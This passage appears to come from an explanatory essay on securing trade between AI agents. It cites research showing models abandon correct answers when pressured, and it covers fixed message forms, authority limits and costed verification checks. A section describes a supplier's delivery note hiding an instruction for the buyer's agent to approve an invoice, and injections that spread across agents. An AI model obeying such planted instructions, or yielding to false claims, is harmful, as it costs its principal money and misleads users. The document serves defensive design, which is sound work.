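Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that an untrained model generally adopted another model's answer if it saw that answer first, even when it would have answered differently alone. They therefore had both models answer separately before any discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own answers alone than when they debated without guidance.

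But an agent doesn't always stand by a judgement it has recorded. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave up an average of 70.5% of its right answers across four datasets when a user suggested a wrong one, even though the model's own answer was already part of the conversation.

A recorded judgement helps more if the agent can work out the answer again. Hussain and Nielbo had models reason step by step before committing to an answer. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, the models kept their right answers 7.2 percentage points more often and accepted right corrections 9.6 points more often. In subjects that depend on memory, neither rate changed significantly. The models could see their peers' answers while they reasoned, so hiding those answers until the models have finished reasoning might help more.

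Reasoning about a challenge takes time and computing power, but it can help an agent correct its mistakes. Lee found that Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when it had at most 96 tokens to respond to a challenge, and 43% when it had 1,024. With the higher limit, it also gave up more of its right answers, 14% instead of 8%, but its accuracy rose by 5.7 points after the challenge, whereas it fell by 1.3 points with the lower limit.

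A buyer's agent could write down its estimate and the evidence for it before opening the supplier's message. A separate program could then let the agent change the estimate only after new evidence passes a check. Asking the agent only for a reason would be a weaker safeguard, because a language model can always produce one.

### Fixed message forms

The buyer can also restrict the supplier's agent to a form with fields for the batch number, the test and the result, which leaves no room for flattery, threats or long arguments. When Tan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, simply repeating a false answer changed 32.2% of right answers, while adding an argument that cited evidence changed 40.9%. When the suggested answer was true, adding this kind of argument raised the share of corrections that the models accepted from 78.1% to 85.8%. Removing the arguments would therefore have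 prevented some harmful changes in these tests, but almost as many useful ones.

Seven smaller open models changed their correct answers about as often after simple repetition as after most arguments. A form with fixed fields would not protect such a model if it believed whatever the supplier entered, so each field also needs evidence. Ghosh's protocol combines fixed fields, such as the amount and order number in a refund request, with four types of claim that a receiver can check.

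Forms also need strict rules for reading them. A browser and another program can interpret the same unusual web address as different sites, so a sender could get one site approved and then use the other. Ghosh's protocol treats a claim as unproven if two programs might read it differently, even if an honest agent sent it.

A form can also keep out useful information. If the supplier notices a crack that no field covers, its agent can't report it. The buyer could add a free-text field and send its contents to a person, or to a model that can't place orders.

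### Instructions hidden in messages

A supplier's agent could also hide an instruction to the buyer's agent in free text, such as a sentence in a delivery note that tells it to approve the invoice. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which one such message makes an agent copy the instruction into its own messages, until the attacker controls every agent in the group. It cites experiments in which defences reduced the spread but often reduced performance too. As a position paper, it doesn't measure that loss of performance.

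*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) lists separating data from instructions among the tools that developers need. The buyer could have a model with no access to money or tools read the supplier's text and fill in a form. A second program would then decide using only the form. A hidden instruction could still make the first model enter a false value, but not place an order. The second program would also miss anything in the text that the form had no field for.

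Limits on authority reduce the damage if an instruction gets through anyway. In Ghosh's main example, a person approves refunds of up to $200 on one order for one hour. If an approval allows delegation, each agent can pass on no more authority than it has. In the tests, the protocol never accepted a lie about authority as proven. A hijacked agent could still request a $200 refund that nobody owes, and an honest agent that needs to refund $210 has to wait for a person's approval.

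### Choosing a method for an order

Suppose an order comes with 100 defect reports, one per crate, and the supplier's agent says that it ran the agreed program for all of them. The sensors sign their readings, so the buyer only has to worry about whether the agent ran the program. Seven in ten suppliers are honest, and the others fake one report to hide a bad crate. A cryptographic proof costs the buyer 1 unit per report. Once it has all the reports, the buyer's agent can accept the supplier's word, ask for proofs of 20 random reports, or ask for proofs of all 100.

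The supplier's word still has a likelihood ratio of 1. A dishonest supplier passes the sample check with probability 0.8, so passing it has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If a false proof passes at most once in a million attempts, the full set of proofs has a ratio of at least a million.

A small order gains the buyer 100 if all the reports are genuine and loses it 100 if one is fake. A large order gains 1,000 or loses 9,000. The table shows the buyer's average gain per order after paying for the proofs. The last column is for a long series of small orders with the same supplier.

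| Method | Cost | Likelihood ratio | Small order | Large order | Repeated small orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's word | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 (declines) | 40 |
| Sample of 20 reports | 20 | 1.25 | 26 | −20 (declines) | 80 |
| Proofs of all 100 reports | 100 | Over a million | −30 | 600 | 0 |

For the small order, the buyer needs a probability of only 0.5 to accept, and its starting probability is 0.7. Checking the sample would catch too few fakes to justify its cost, and the full proofs would cost more than the buyer could gain.

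The large order requires a probability of 0.9. A clean sample raises the buyer's probability only from 0.7 to about 0.74, so the buyer would spend 20 and still decline. The full proofs let the buyer accept the honest suppliers and reject the others.

With repeated orders, the sample can deter cheating. Suppose a supplier gains 50 if a fake report goes undetected but loses all future trade if the buyer catches it. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, cheating isn't profitable if the future trade is worth at least 200. Every supplier that cares about that trade then sends genuine reports, and the buyer gains 100 per order minus 20 for the sample. The figure for relying on the supplier's word assumes that the buyer can't trace a failed part back to a fake report. If it can, the fear of losing future trade may keep some suppliers honest without any audits.

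The sample won't deter a supplier if a single fake report would earn it more than a quarter of the value of its future trade, so the buyer should switch to the full proofs for an unusually large order.
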